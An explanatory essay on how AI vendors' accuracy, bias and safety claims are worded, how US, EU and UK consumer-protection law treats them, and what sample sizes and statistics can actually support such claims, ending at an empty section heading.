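# AI vendors' assurance claims and what evaluations can support

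## What an assurance claim is and how it is checked

An assurance claim is a seller's or certifier's statement that a product has a property the buyer relies on and cannot easily check. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products, and the firms that audit and certify them, describe these products as accurate, unbiased, safe, transparent or certified. Buyers act on these claims. A school may discipline a student because a detector flagged an essay, and an employer may reject an applicant because of a hiring test score.

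Assurance claims are harder to check than ordinary product descriptions. Anyone can find out in a minute whether a chatbot answers in French, but an employer can't tell from using a hiring test whether it wrongly screens out good applicants, because the employer never meets those applicants. A proper check would take many trials on cases with known answers, which few buyers have. Other people depend on these claims too. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper about tests of the most capable AI models, includes regulators that issue conformity decisions and the wider public among those an overstated claim can harm.

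Safety engineers use "assurance" more strictly, to mean "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) adopts definitions in which a claim is a true-or-false statement that puts limits on the value of some property and on the uncertainty about that value. By this standard, "Our detector labels at least 97 percent of student essays correctly, with 95 percent confidence" is a claim, but "our detector is accurate" is not. Most marketing is less specific than the first example but more specific than the second.

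### Boasts, earnings promises and fake AI

A capability boast describes what a product can do too loosely for any test to settle. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI quotes the company's head, Sam Altman, promoting GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". It is hard to say what test score would make that false. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI assured parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, which is an assurance claim.

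The line between a slogan and an assurance claim is not sharp, because a boast is an assurance claim if a buyer can reasonably read it as a promise of quality. For example, DoNotPay, an online legal service, called itself "the world's first robot lawyer", which sounds like a slogan. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, treated it as more than a slogan. It alleged that DoNotPay had promised a substitute for a human lawyer's expertise and had never tested whether its chatbot reached that level.

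Ascend Ecom, another target of the same FTC sweep, allegedly told customers that its AI tools would help their online stores bring in five-figure monthly sums by the second year. Customers could check this earnings promise against their bank statements, whereas a school with a poor detector may never find out that it is poor.

Some products marketed as AI contain little or none. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes an indictment alleging that the founder of the shopping app nate told investors that AI completed its purchases, when contractors did the work and the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". In 2026 the FTC alleged that Cox Media Group's "AI-powered" service for listening in on conversations near smart devices consisted of resold email lists. Such cases can be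 settled by inspecting how the company operates, without statistics. Cases are harder when a product has a small amount of AI. Cooley's *FTC Warns to Keep Your AI Claims in Check*, a law firm's summary of 2023 FTC staff guidance, reports the staff's advice that using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product.

### The forms that claims take

The evidence needed to support an assurance claim depends on its wording. An absolute claim allows no exceptions. For example, IntelliVision, a maker of face recognition software, advertised "Zero gender or racial bias", according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company. No finite test can prove that there is zero bias, and one solid counterexample refutes the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a more modest example, a system that is "acceptably safe for document summarisation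 within approved enterprise environments". This claim allows some failures and specifies a use, though "acceptably" still needs to be defined by a number.

Some assurance claims are numerical. Workado promoted its detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate, according to the FTC. A figure like this is easier to check than an adjective, provided the seller explains what it is a percentage of.

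IntelliVision also told trade customers that it had "one of the highest accuracy rates on the market". A comparative claim needs a named set of rivals and a test that all of them took. When nobody can quantify safety outright, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* recognises a more limited comparative claim, that a new version is at least as safe as the old one on relevant benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). This is an honest fallback, but the new version may still have the old one's faults.

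Procedural claims describe what the seller did but not what it found. For example, Hirevue, which sells AI-scored job interviews, lists "Rigorously tested controls" on its page *Our Science*. By itself, that claim would be true even if the test results had been poor. The page also reports some outcomes, such as that high-scoring candidates are more than three times as likely to earn high performance ratings. An outsider with the data could check that.

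A claim by credential relies on a third party's authority. *Equity by Design*, from AssessFirst, another seller of hiring tests, uses the phrase "Certified bias-free" and names Holistic AI as an outside auditor. The value of such a phrase depends on what the certifier examined. A certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers an organisation's procedures for managing AI, not the performance of a product.

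### From the word to the conditions of use

In the claim "our detector is 98 percent accurate", the word "accurate" presumably refers to the ability to tell machine-written text from human writing. The metric is the share of texts the detector labels correctly, the test data are a particular collection of texts, and the result is 98 percent. The conditions of use are whatever customers paste in. A seller can be honest about each of these and still make a misleading claim, because any two of them can fail to match.

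The first gap is that a claim can be ambiguous. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, pointed out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that "bias" in software might mean unequal error rates across groups, discriminatory intent by the developers, or a lack of care in training. IntelliVision had not specified which it meant, so he concluded that the company had to support every reading a reasonable consumer might adopt.

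The word "verifiable" is a similar case. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes that a claim about a stored record should state the property, the mechanism that supports it, the assumptions, the threat it addresses and what it does not establish. One of its examples is a record of a person's approval. A digital fingerprint of the record, stored with an outside service, can support the claim that the record matches the version that existed on a certain date, but it cannot show that the person read what they were approving.

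Once the property is clear, the metric has to capture it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. AssessFirst's page, for example, names the four-fifths rule as the metric for its "bias-free" claim. The rule uses the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, another vendor's summary of its own bias audit, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of potential bias. A tool that selects 50 percent of men and 41 percent of women has a ratio of 0.82 and passes, although many readers of the words "bias-free" would not expect a nine-point difference.

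AI researchers have the same trouble with their own tests. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a comparison of the AI ethics and AI safety literatures, found that about three-quarters of the papers in each discussed the need to support safety claims with evidence. It cites a warning from Levinstein and Herrmann about probes, which are tools that read a model's internal states. A probe meant to detect whether the model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not".

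Some assurance claims concern a social property but are supported only by a technical metric. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues that machine-learning papers usually support claims of social benefit with performance numbers alone. It contrasts published praise of face recognition as "convenient" with the false arrest of Robert Williams, which followed a face recognition error. One such arrest is consistent with a low average error rate, because a system that makes very few errors per comparison can still pick out the wrong person when it searches a large database. This fits the paper's argument, since the performance number does not measure the risk of false arrest.

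Test results can mislead if the test set is too small or unrepresentative. A detector that labels 98 of 100 test texts correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 93 to 99 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A test set of long, unedited chatbot answers would probably overstate almost any detector's accuracy.

Even when a test set is large and fair, an average score can hide the failures that matter. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews evidence that language models do much worse on rare facts than on common ones. In one study it cites, open-source models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases even when the prompt contained the relevant symptoms, though newer models may have narrowed that gap. If rare diseases make up 1 percent of the test cases, missing 60 percent of them lowers the average score by only 0.6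 percentage points.

The last gap, between the result and the conditions of use, is probably the hardest for buyers to see. It is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data in the test and the data in use. Workado's detector is an example if the allegations in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) are right, because its developers had trained it to classify academic writing and its customers submitted marketing copy. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) gives the general principle that test evidence supports a claim about a system in the field only as far as the test conditions match the real ones. Unless someone argues for that match, a claim and its test reports give only the appearance of assurance.

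A seller can narrow this gap by claiming less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots, asks that a claim specify the system version, the tasks, the operating conditions and the changes that would call for a new test. But *The Evaluation Differential* warns that, under its own method for restricting safety claims, if the developer alone decides what counts as normal use, the audit may approve only what the developer already wanted to say.

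### False claims and unsupported claims

A claim is false when the product lacks the claimed property, and unsupported when the seller lacks adequate evidence for it. An unsupported claim may well be true. Lawyers use "substantiation" for the evidence a seller should have before making a factual claim. The FTC distinguished the two faults in its IntelliVision complaint. One count alleges that statements about accuracy and training data were false or misleading, and another alleges that the statements about bias were either false or "not substantiated at the time".

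*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows how a claim can be probably true and still lack support. Developers compress language models to make them cheaper to run, and often state that the smaller version performs as well as the original. The paper audits 16 such statements from research papers, official model pages and vendors' documentation. The audit checked whether each evaluation was large enough to detect the loss described as negligible. The paper notes that several of the claims were very probably correct all the same.

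Suppose a developer tests the original model on 200 questions and the compressed one on another 200, and both get 90 percent right. The margin of error on the difference is about six points. If the true accuracies were 90 and 87 percent, the compressed model would still match or beat the original in roughly one such trial in five. The developer could truthfully report finding no loss, but the test would not establish that there was none.

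### Error rates and the base rate

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right, so it doesn't distinguish between mistakes that affect different people. For a detector of machine-written text, the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. The false negative rate is the share of machine-written texts that it misses, and sensitivity is the share that it catches. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-written, which is what a teacher with a flagged essay wants to know. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all the texts checked that are machine-written.

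Suppose a university runs a detector with 98 percent sensitivity and a 2 percent false positive rate on 10,000 texts, 100 of which are machine-written.

| | Machine-written | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 9,702 | 9,704 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies 9,800 of the 10,000 texts correctly, so a seller who advertises 98 percent accuracy is telling the truth. But 198 of its 296 flags are on texts written by humans, so its precision is 98 divided by 296, or 33 percent. A detector that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on the same texts. The tool can still narrow 10,000 texts to 296 that deserve a second look, missing only two that were AI-written. But a flag is very weak grounds for an accusation, because about two in three are wrong.

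The general formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the same two error rates, precision rises to 84 percent when one text in ten is machine-written and to 98 percent when half are. A seller who tests on equal numbers of human and machine texts will therefore measure 98 percent precision, while a customer with few cheats will find that only 33 percent of flags are correct. To reach 90 percent precision at the university's base rate, the detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.11 percent, roughly a twentieth of its current rate.

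An accuracy figure also does not show how the errors divide between human and machine-written texts. On a test set with equal numbers of each, a detector that catches every machine-written text but wrongly flags 4 percent of the human ones scores 98 percent, and so does a detector that misses 4 percent of the machine-written texts but never flags a human one. On the university's 10,000 texts, the first would wrongly accuse 396 people, while the second would wrongly accuse nobody and miss four machine-written texts.

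## When the law treats a claim as supported

In the United States, the main federal rule on AI advertising is Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC explained how it interprets the ban on deception in two policy statements, which it appended to decisions in 1984 and still applies.

In the statement on deception, originally a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) summarized its past cases in three elements. First, the seller must have said, omitted or done something likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what customers buy or do. The other statement, on advertising substantiation, adds that a seller needs evidence for a factual claim before making it.

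### Applying the deception test

The words of an express claim settle what it means, while an implied claim comes from the advertisement as a whole. The FTC cites a Listerine label that put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a mention of colds and sore throats. Neither phrase promised a cure, but the FTC found that together they implied the mouthwash could prevent or cure colds. An AI detector's accuracy figure, printed beside praise from a university's misconduct office, might similarly imply that the tool is good enough to use in misconduct cases.

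A seller can also deceive by staying silent, though it doesn't have to disclose everything a buyer would like to know. Offering a product for sale implies that it is fit for its purpose. A company that sells a detector for grading short answers, knowing that it fails on short texts, can therefore deceive buyers even if it never mentions length.

The FTC doesn't need to show that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. A federal appeals court confirmed both points in *Federal Trade Commission v. Corpay, Inc.* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Rosenbaum. Corpay sold fuel cards to businesses and argued that few customers had complained about missing discounts. The court answered that an advertisement can be likely to deceive even if nobody complains. This matters for AI products because customers often never discover the errors these products make.

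Sellers are not responsible for unreasonable readings, such as the FTC's example of a shopper who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a claim can be deceptive if it misleads only "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The FTC also considers the audience. It judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know, and an advertisement selling a cure to dying patients by how it would affect an ordinary member of that group.

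Materiality is rarely hard to establish for assurance claims. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that companies don't pay to advertise things buyers don't care about. It also generally treats claims about safety, effectiveness and cost as material. A seller may try to rebut the presumption.

In the 1983 statement, the FTC also says it will think hard before suing over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat business. Assurance claims are nearly the opposite case, so the same reasoning favours closer scrutiny of them.

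### Claims with more than one meaning

A seller is liable if any reasonable meaning of a claim is false, even if the main meaning is true. Under the substantiation statement, sellers should also be aware of the reasonable meanings of their advertisements and are expected to have evidence for them in advance.

This rule matters a lot for statistics. The seller of the detector in the university example could truthfully advertise 98 percent accuracy. But a teacher could easily take that to mean a flagged essay is 98 percent likely to be machine-written, when the right figure there was 33 percent. If a significant minority of teachers read the claim that way, and the FTC considered the reading reasonable, the seller would be liable even though the accuracy figure was true. The FTC might well need a survey to show how teachers read the claim, since it sometimes requires outside evidence of what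 an implied claim conveys.

### Evidence before the claim

The requirement to have evidence in advance goes back to the FTC's Pfizer decision of 1972. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the case, quotes the agency's warning that a claim made without a "reasonable basis" breaks the law "[w]hether or not the claim [was] true". The reasoning is that a factual claim implies that the seller has grounds for it, so a company that guesses correctly has still misled its customers about those grounds.

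How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on the claim. If an advertisement says "tests prove" or "studies show", the FTC expects the vendor to have at least the support the advertisement claims. Otherwise the agency weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount of evidence that experts in the field think reasonable. For an AI-text detector, most of these factors favor a demanding standard. A false accusation can seriously harm a student, and collecting a few thousand essays of known origin isn't very expensive. The factors conflict more for a claim that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, because the harm could be large but thorough testing is expensive and experts disagree about how to do it.

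A good test result obtained after the advertisement has run does not undo the violation. The FTC may still consider it when deciding whether a lawsuit is worthwhile, whether apparent flaws in the earlier evidence mattered, or what terms to set in an order. The statement says that suing is often inappropriate if later evidence proves the claim true. In practice, a seller whose untested claim turns out to be right has a fair chance of avoiding a lawsuit, though the FTC can still sue.

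### What "competent and reliable" means for software

FTC settlements usually require "competent and reliable" evidence for future claims. The most detailed version for an AI product is in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), a consent order that the FTC proposed and later made final. A consent order is a settlement that binds a company's future conduct, and Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under this order, qualified people must have conducted and evaluated the tests objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The evidence must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body" of relevant evidence, so Workado can't rely on a favorable test and ignore unfavorable ones.

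Workado must have adequate, timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. This requirement is especially demanding for a detector because new chatbots write differently from old ones. A result that supported the claim in January may not support it in December, even if the detector has not changed.

The order's list of records covers most of the gaps between a word and its evidence that the previous section described. Workado has to keep:

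- the reasons for its choice of methods and metrics
- the test data, including how many texts fall into each class
- documents on any steps taken to keep training data out of the test set
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected uses
- statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which are tables of right and wrong answers like the one for the university's 10,000 texts.

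The company must also keep studies and complaints that cast doubt on its claims. The comparable order in the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* requires IntelliVision to record how many different people appear in its test images, as well as how many images there are. This is sensible because testing on a thousand photographs of ten people provides little evidence about performance on everyone else.

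Neither order sets a minimum accuracy or sample size. Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note on the Workado case, says that the evidence standards for AI performance claims are "still being developed". I think "generally accepted" will be the hardest part to apply. Nobody has a way to test whether a chatbot is safe for teenagers that is as settled as medicine's way of testing a headache pill. A strict reader of the phrase could conclude that no seller may claim yet that its chatbot is safe for teenagers.

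### Puffery, and three phrases on the line

Puffery is exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously, and the FTC generally leaves it alone. The Pfizer decision described it as the kind of statement for which neither the agency nor the consumer "would expect documentation". The FTC also tends not to pursue honest opinions if buyers understand whose they are and what they are based on. But an opinion can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't hold it or misstates its basis, or if buyers reasonably take it as fact. The agency generally treats expert opinions as statements of fact, because people rely on experts.

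Context can turn a boast into a claim. One seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was mere puffery. The FTC disagreed. Nobody would have taken "miracle" literally, but alongside the seller's other exaggerations, the phrase helped persuade buyers that the antenna was better than its rivals.

The phrase "Trustworthy AI" alone on a banner is probably puffery, because it doesn't specify a property or a test, and few buyers would ask for evidence. But if the same phrase appears above a list of audits and error rates on a page aimed at hospitals, a reasonable buyer could take it to mean that someone had checked the product and found it reliable enough for clinical use. The seller would then need evidence of that.

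I doubt that a seller could defend "our safest model yet" by arguing that buyers discount it as they would "our best coffee yet". Taste is subjective, but developers run safety tests on successive models and publish the scores, so buyers have good reason to think that the claim is based on a comparison. The FTC has also long demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims.

Deciding what the comparison covers is harder. Suppose the new model gives harmful answers to 1 percent of test prompts, down from 2 percent, but does worse than the old one on prompts about self-harm. The claim is true on average, but it is false if a parent reads it as a promise about every serious danger. Another buyer may take "safest" to refer to the total risk from using the model. A lower failure rate would not show that the total risk is lower, because a more capable model could fail less often but do more damage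 when it fails.

"Hallucination-free" is a factual claim. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, so the phrase is an absolute claim, like "zero bias", and one confirmed example refutes it. The seller might privately mean something narrower, such as that every citation links to a real document, but a lawyer using the tool could reasonably expect the document to support the sentence that cites it as well. The phrase also puts the likelihood of hallucinations at zero. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC took the position in a policy statement proposed in July 2026 that misrepresenting how likely wrong outputs are can break the law, although wrong outputs alone don't necessarily do so.

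Under these rules, a company that publishes an error rate has to defend it, while one that only calls its product "trustworthy" may not have to defend anything. This gives vague sellers an advantage, even though buyers would learn more from an error rate.

### When a disclaimer works

A disclaimer works if it changes what a reasonable reader understands from the whole advertisement. It usually fails in small print under a bold headline, because many people read only the headline. A seller who attracts customers with a deceptive claim cannot defend it by offering a money-back guarantee or by telling them the truth later.

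The Corpay advertisements show that small print can fail to correct a misleading claim. One advertisement offered savings of 5 cents a gallon and named Chevron and Texaco among the places that accepted the card, but the small print said the discount did not apply at those brands. According to the FTC's analyst, customers of one card with an advertised discount of 5 cents saved an average of 0.1 cents a gallon. The court noted that the disclaimers were too small to suggest that customers read them, and that those who did would have found vague and arguably contradictory terms.

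Larger print would not have solved the second problem. Law360's *False Ad Suit Shows Need for Clear Conspicuous Disclosure*, a commentary on the case, points out that even a clear disclosure should not contradict the main claim. A vendor therefore can't fix a "hallucination-free" claim by adding "AI can make mistakes", because the two statements can't both be true.

Qualifications can work when they narrow a claim without reversing it. The FTC once accepted a small-print note about which brands' repair technicians a survey had covered, because the detail had limited relevance. In another case, it accepted that an advertisement's text corrected a possibly misleading headline, because people had to read the text to enter the contest. The safest course is to put the limit in the claim itself. For example, "98 percent of unedited English essays over 500 words labelled correctly" gives a teacher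 much of the information that "98 percent accurate" omits.

### Sales to businesses

Many buyers of AI products are organisations, such as employers and schools. Section 5 does not define "consumer", and the FTC has long applied it to small and medium-sized businesses, as Bieker and Leach explain in *The FTC Thinks B2B 'Customers' Are 'Consumers'* (2022). They found only a handful of district court challenges, all of which seemed to be decided in the agency's favour. In one, *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (2008), Judge Cole used "consumers" for small businesses and for religious and other non-profit organisations that had leased telephone equipment.

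Corpay also argued that its customers, such as Coca-Cola and FedEx, were too sophisticated to be fooled. The court rejected this because such companies made up at most 10 percent of Corpay's business, and most of its other customers lacked similar expertise. Since the test depends on the audience the seller targets, a vendor that sells only to specialist laboratories would have a better argument than Corpay did, but one that sells hiring software to small firms would not.

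An important limitation for AI is that the test depends on whether a claim misled the customer, while the person harmed by a bad detector or hiring tool is often someone else. A student whom a detector wrongly flags, for example, never relied on the advertisement. The rule protects that student only indirectly, by discouraging the claim that led the school to buy the tool.

### The European and British rules

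The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) uses a similar basic test. A practice is misleading if it is likely to change a purchasing decision and either contains false information or is likely to deceive the average consumer, even with literally correct statements. The directive also allows obvious exaggeration. But it defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, so an employer buying a hiring tool has to rely on other law, such as the EU's separate directive on misleading advertising.

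The bigger difference is how the law treats missing evidence. Article 12 of the directive requires member states to let courts or regulators demand proof of a factual claim where that is appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader's proof is missing or inadequate, the court or regulator may treat the claim as inaccurate, whereas in the US making a claim without support is itself a violation. Article 12 also doesn't expressly require the trader to have held the evidence when it made the claim, so a test run afterwards could in principle be enough.

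The UK's current rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. *New Consumer Protection Framework After the DMCCA 2024*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, says the Act restates the earlier rules on unfair practices without material change. Section 195, *Substantiation of claims*, gives the Competition and Markets Authority a power much like the one in Article 12, but the regulator can demand evidence for a factual claim only after it has issued a provisional notice and the trader has responded. It can then find the claim inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate.

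### Can "safe" or "fair" be false?

One objection is that some words are too contested for a regulator to judge claims that use them true or false. People disagree, partly on moral grounds, about what makes a decision fair. They also disagree about how much risk something can carry and still be called safe. If the FTC sues over such a word, it seems to be imposing its own definition and punishing a company that honestly holds a different one.

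If a seller argues that a word in its claim is ambiguous, the usual reply is that the seller chose the word and could have stated a narrower meaning. FTC Commissioner Andrew Ferguson took this view of IntelliVision's "zero bias" claim, though he said he was not voting to fix the meaning of "bias". The FTC only has to identify a meaning that reasonable buyers would give the word and check whether the product fits it.

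I find the reply convincing for most advertising, because adding the definition is so easy. It is less convincing when the reasonable meanings conflict. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect test generally can't give both groups equal error rates and equal precision, yet a reasonable buyer could understand "fair" to mean either. A seller that uses the word without explanation may then need evidence that no real product could provide. In effect, the rule allows the word only with a definition, such as "equal false positive rates for men and women, within one percentage point".

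## What a test result can and cannot support

The FTC's consent orders require reliable tests but set no minimum sample size. When a seller claims that errors are very rare, a short calculation gives the minimum.

### Zero errors in n trials

Suppose a product makes an error in a share p of cases, and a tester checks n cases. Suppose also that the cases are independent, so that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Each case is free of errors with probability 1 − p, and all n are free of errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is below 5 percent for some value of p, a clean test lets the tester reject that value with 95 percent confidence. The highest error rate that survives is the solution of

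(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the approximate 95 percent upper limit on the error rate after n independent trials with no errors.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can rule out a risk above 1 in 100, but not a risk of 1 in 500.

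The exact formula, which *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses as a stopping rule for tests, gives these numbers:

| Claimed error rate | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A product can pass such a test reliably only if its true error rate is well below the claimed limit. In the same paper's example, a product with a true error rate of half the claimed limit passes only 22 percent of the time. At a tenth of the limit, it would pass about 74 percent of the time. A single error doesn't rule out the claim, but it raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/n, so a seller who finds one severe error would need about 474,000 cases to support a rate below 1 in 100,000.

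*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule of three is pessimistic, and that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such limits. This is a fair criticism of 3/n as an estimate, because the true rate is probably lower, and a hospital comparing two products shouldn't mark one down just because its maker tested it on fewer patients. But a seller who advertises "less than 1 in 100,000" is stating an upper limit, and the rule of three is the right tool for checking one.

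### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment for staff. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company over its accuracy claims. The Texas Attorney General's press release (2024) quotes the main claim as an error rate or "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement document also lists a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent, which is the same number expressed as a percentage.

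At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. According to the press release, the attorney general's investigation found that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived those hospitals. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to ensure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on the products.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing", that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces also said it had not made a financial settlement. The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. The agreement did not settle whether the advertised rate was accurate.

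By the rule of three, supporting the claim takes about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to test. But someone has to compare each summary with the patient's record, and at five minutes apiece, 300,000 checks take 25,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 or 13 people. Counting complaints from hospitals would take far less work, but it would miss every error that the staff didn't notice or report. Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and if they catch only half of the severe ones, the seller needs twice as many summaries.

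The claim, as the attorney general quotes it, also has no unit. A doctor would probably take it to mean one severe error per 100,000 summaries. If it meant one per 100,000 statements, and each summary contained 20 statements, that would be one severe error per 5,000 summaries. Supporting that version would take only about 15,000 summaries with no severe errors, or somewhat more because statements about the same patient aren't fully independent.

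A seller can sometimes avoid the 300,000 checks by splitting the claim in two. Suppose the software makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts, and a separate review step misses fewer than 1 in 100 of those errors. Together, these would put the rate of missed severe errors below 1 in 100,000 drafts. The seller could test the software on about 3,000 drafts and the review step on about 300 planted errors. The weakness is that multiplying the two rates assumes the review step catches the software's real errors as easily as the planted ones. Errors the software makes, such as a plausible but wrong drug dose, may also be hard for the reviewer to spot.

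### Failures that have not appeared yet

The rule of three treats all errors alike, but a developer who finds a failure in testing can usually fix it. The remaining worry is a kind of failure that testing has not yet found. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will produce one.

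A 1953 method estimates the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more to find. The same reasoning applies to test failures. If 1,000 test sessions produced six kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session produces a new kind of failure is roughly 6 in 1,000.

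Developers rarely decide in advance how long to test, which invalidates ordinary statistical guarantees. Suppose a product has a true error rate of 1 percent, and its developer tests it in batches of 300 until one batch has no errors. Any one batch has about a 5 percent chance of having no errors, but the chance that at least one of 20 batches has none is about 63 percent. If the developer reports only that batch, the rule of three is misleading. Li and colleagues' method gives a limit on the error rate that stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. They also show how a cheap automated judge can replace some of the human checking without losing the guarantee.

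The basic form of the guarantee assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the system will be given in use. It also covers only how often new failures will occur, not how much damage they will do.

### "No loss of quality"

Vendors need large tests to support claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. In the earlier example, a test with 200 questions per model could miss a three-point fall in accuracy, and smaller falls are even harder to detect.

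Suppose a model gets 80 percent of questions right, and a customer would mind a fall of one point. Testers conventionally accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and ask for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, which they call 80 percent power. If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 25,000

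The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and represent the two conventions. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.8 × 0.2, and the fall to detect is 0.01, or one percentage point. The formula divides by the square of that fall, so detecting a half-point fall takes four times as many questions.

The test can be much smaller if both models answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so only those that exactly one model gets right add noise. In the formula, the share of such questions replaces 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.32. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* found a median share of 12 percent across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. At that share, the test needs about 9,400 questions. For one vendor's more recent releases, the median was 4.8 percent, and about 3,800 questions would be enough.

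To support a claim of no loss, a seller must name a margin, the largest difference it considers too small to matter. It can then claim equivalence if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of two points, a measured fall of half a point passes if the interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.2, but not if it runs from a fall of 2.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The seller must choose the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards it can always pick one wide enough to pass.

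The paper's audit of published claims applied this standard. Its author fixed the protocol and the list of claims before computing any verdicts. Of the 17 claims, seven came from papers on compression methods, seven from developers' own model pages and three from vendors' documentation. One was later dropped because the quoted sentence did not appear in its source.

| What the audit looked for | Claims that had it, out of 16 |
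|---|---|
| A numerical margin set in advance | 0 |
| Question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim | 0 |
| Enough detail to judge the size of the test | 11 |
| A test large enough for a two-point margin | 10 |

The eleventh claim with enough detail to assess came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, a compression method. Its test had 1,838 questions and needed an estimated 2,010, but 1,838 would be enough if the two models disagreed slightly less often than the audit assumed. For two of the claims the audit could not assess, both among the most cited results in the field, the main evidence was a chart without readable numbers.

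The audit's formula sets the required number of questions too low. When two models are truly equal, a test of that size has a 60 percent chance of certifying them, not the stated 80 percent, so the required numbers should be about 39 percent higher. The ten favourable verdicts still hold, because those tests were large enough even for a one-point margin, which takes four times as many questions. Most of the developers whose tests the audit could assess had therefore done enough testing, but they had not said what they were testing for or released the data others would need to check.

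A compressed model can also score the same as the original and still differ in ways that matter to a customer. In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of these the compressed model got different questions right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy, but a customer who relied on the model for some of the first 34 questions would now get wrong answers.

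### The right score for the wrong property

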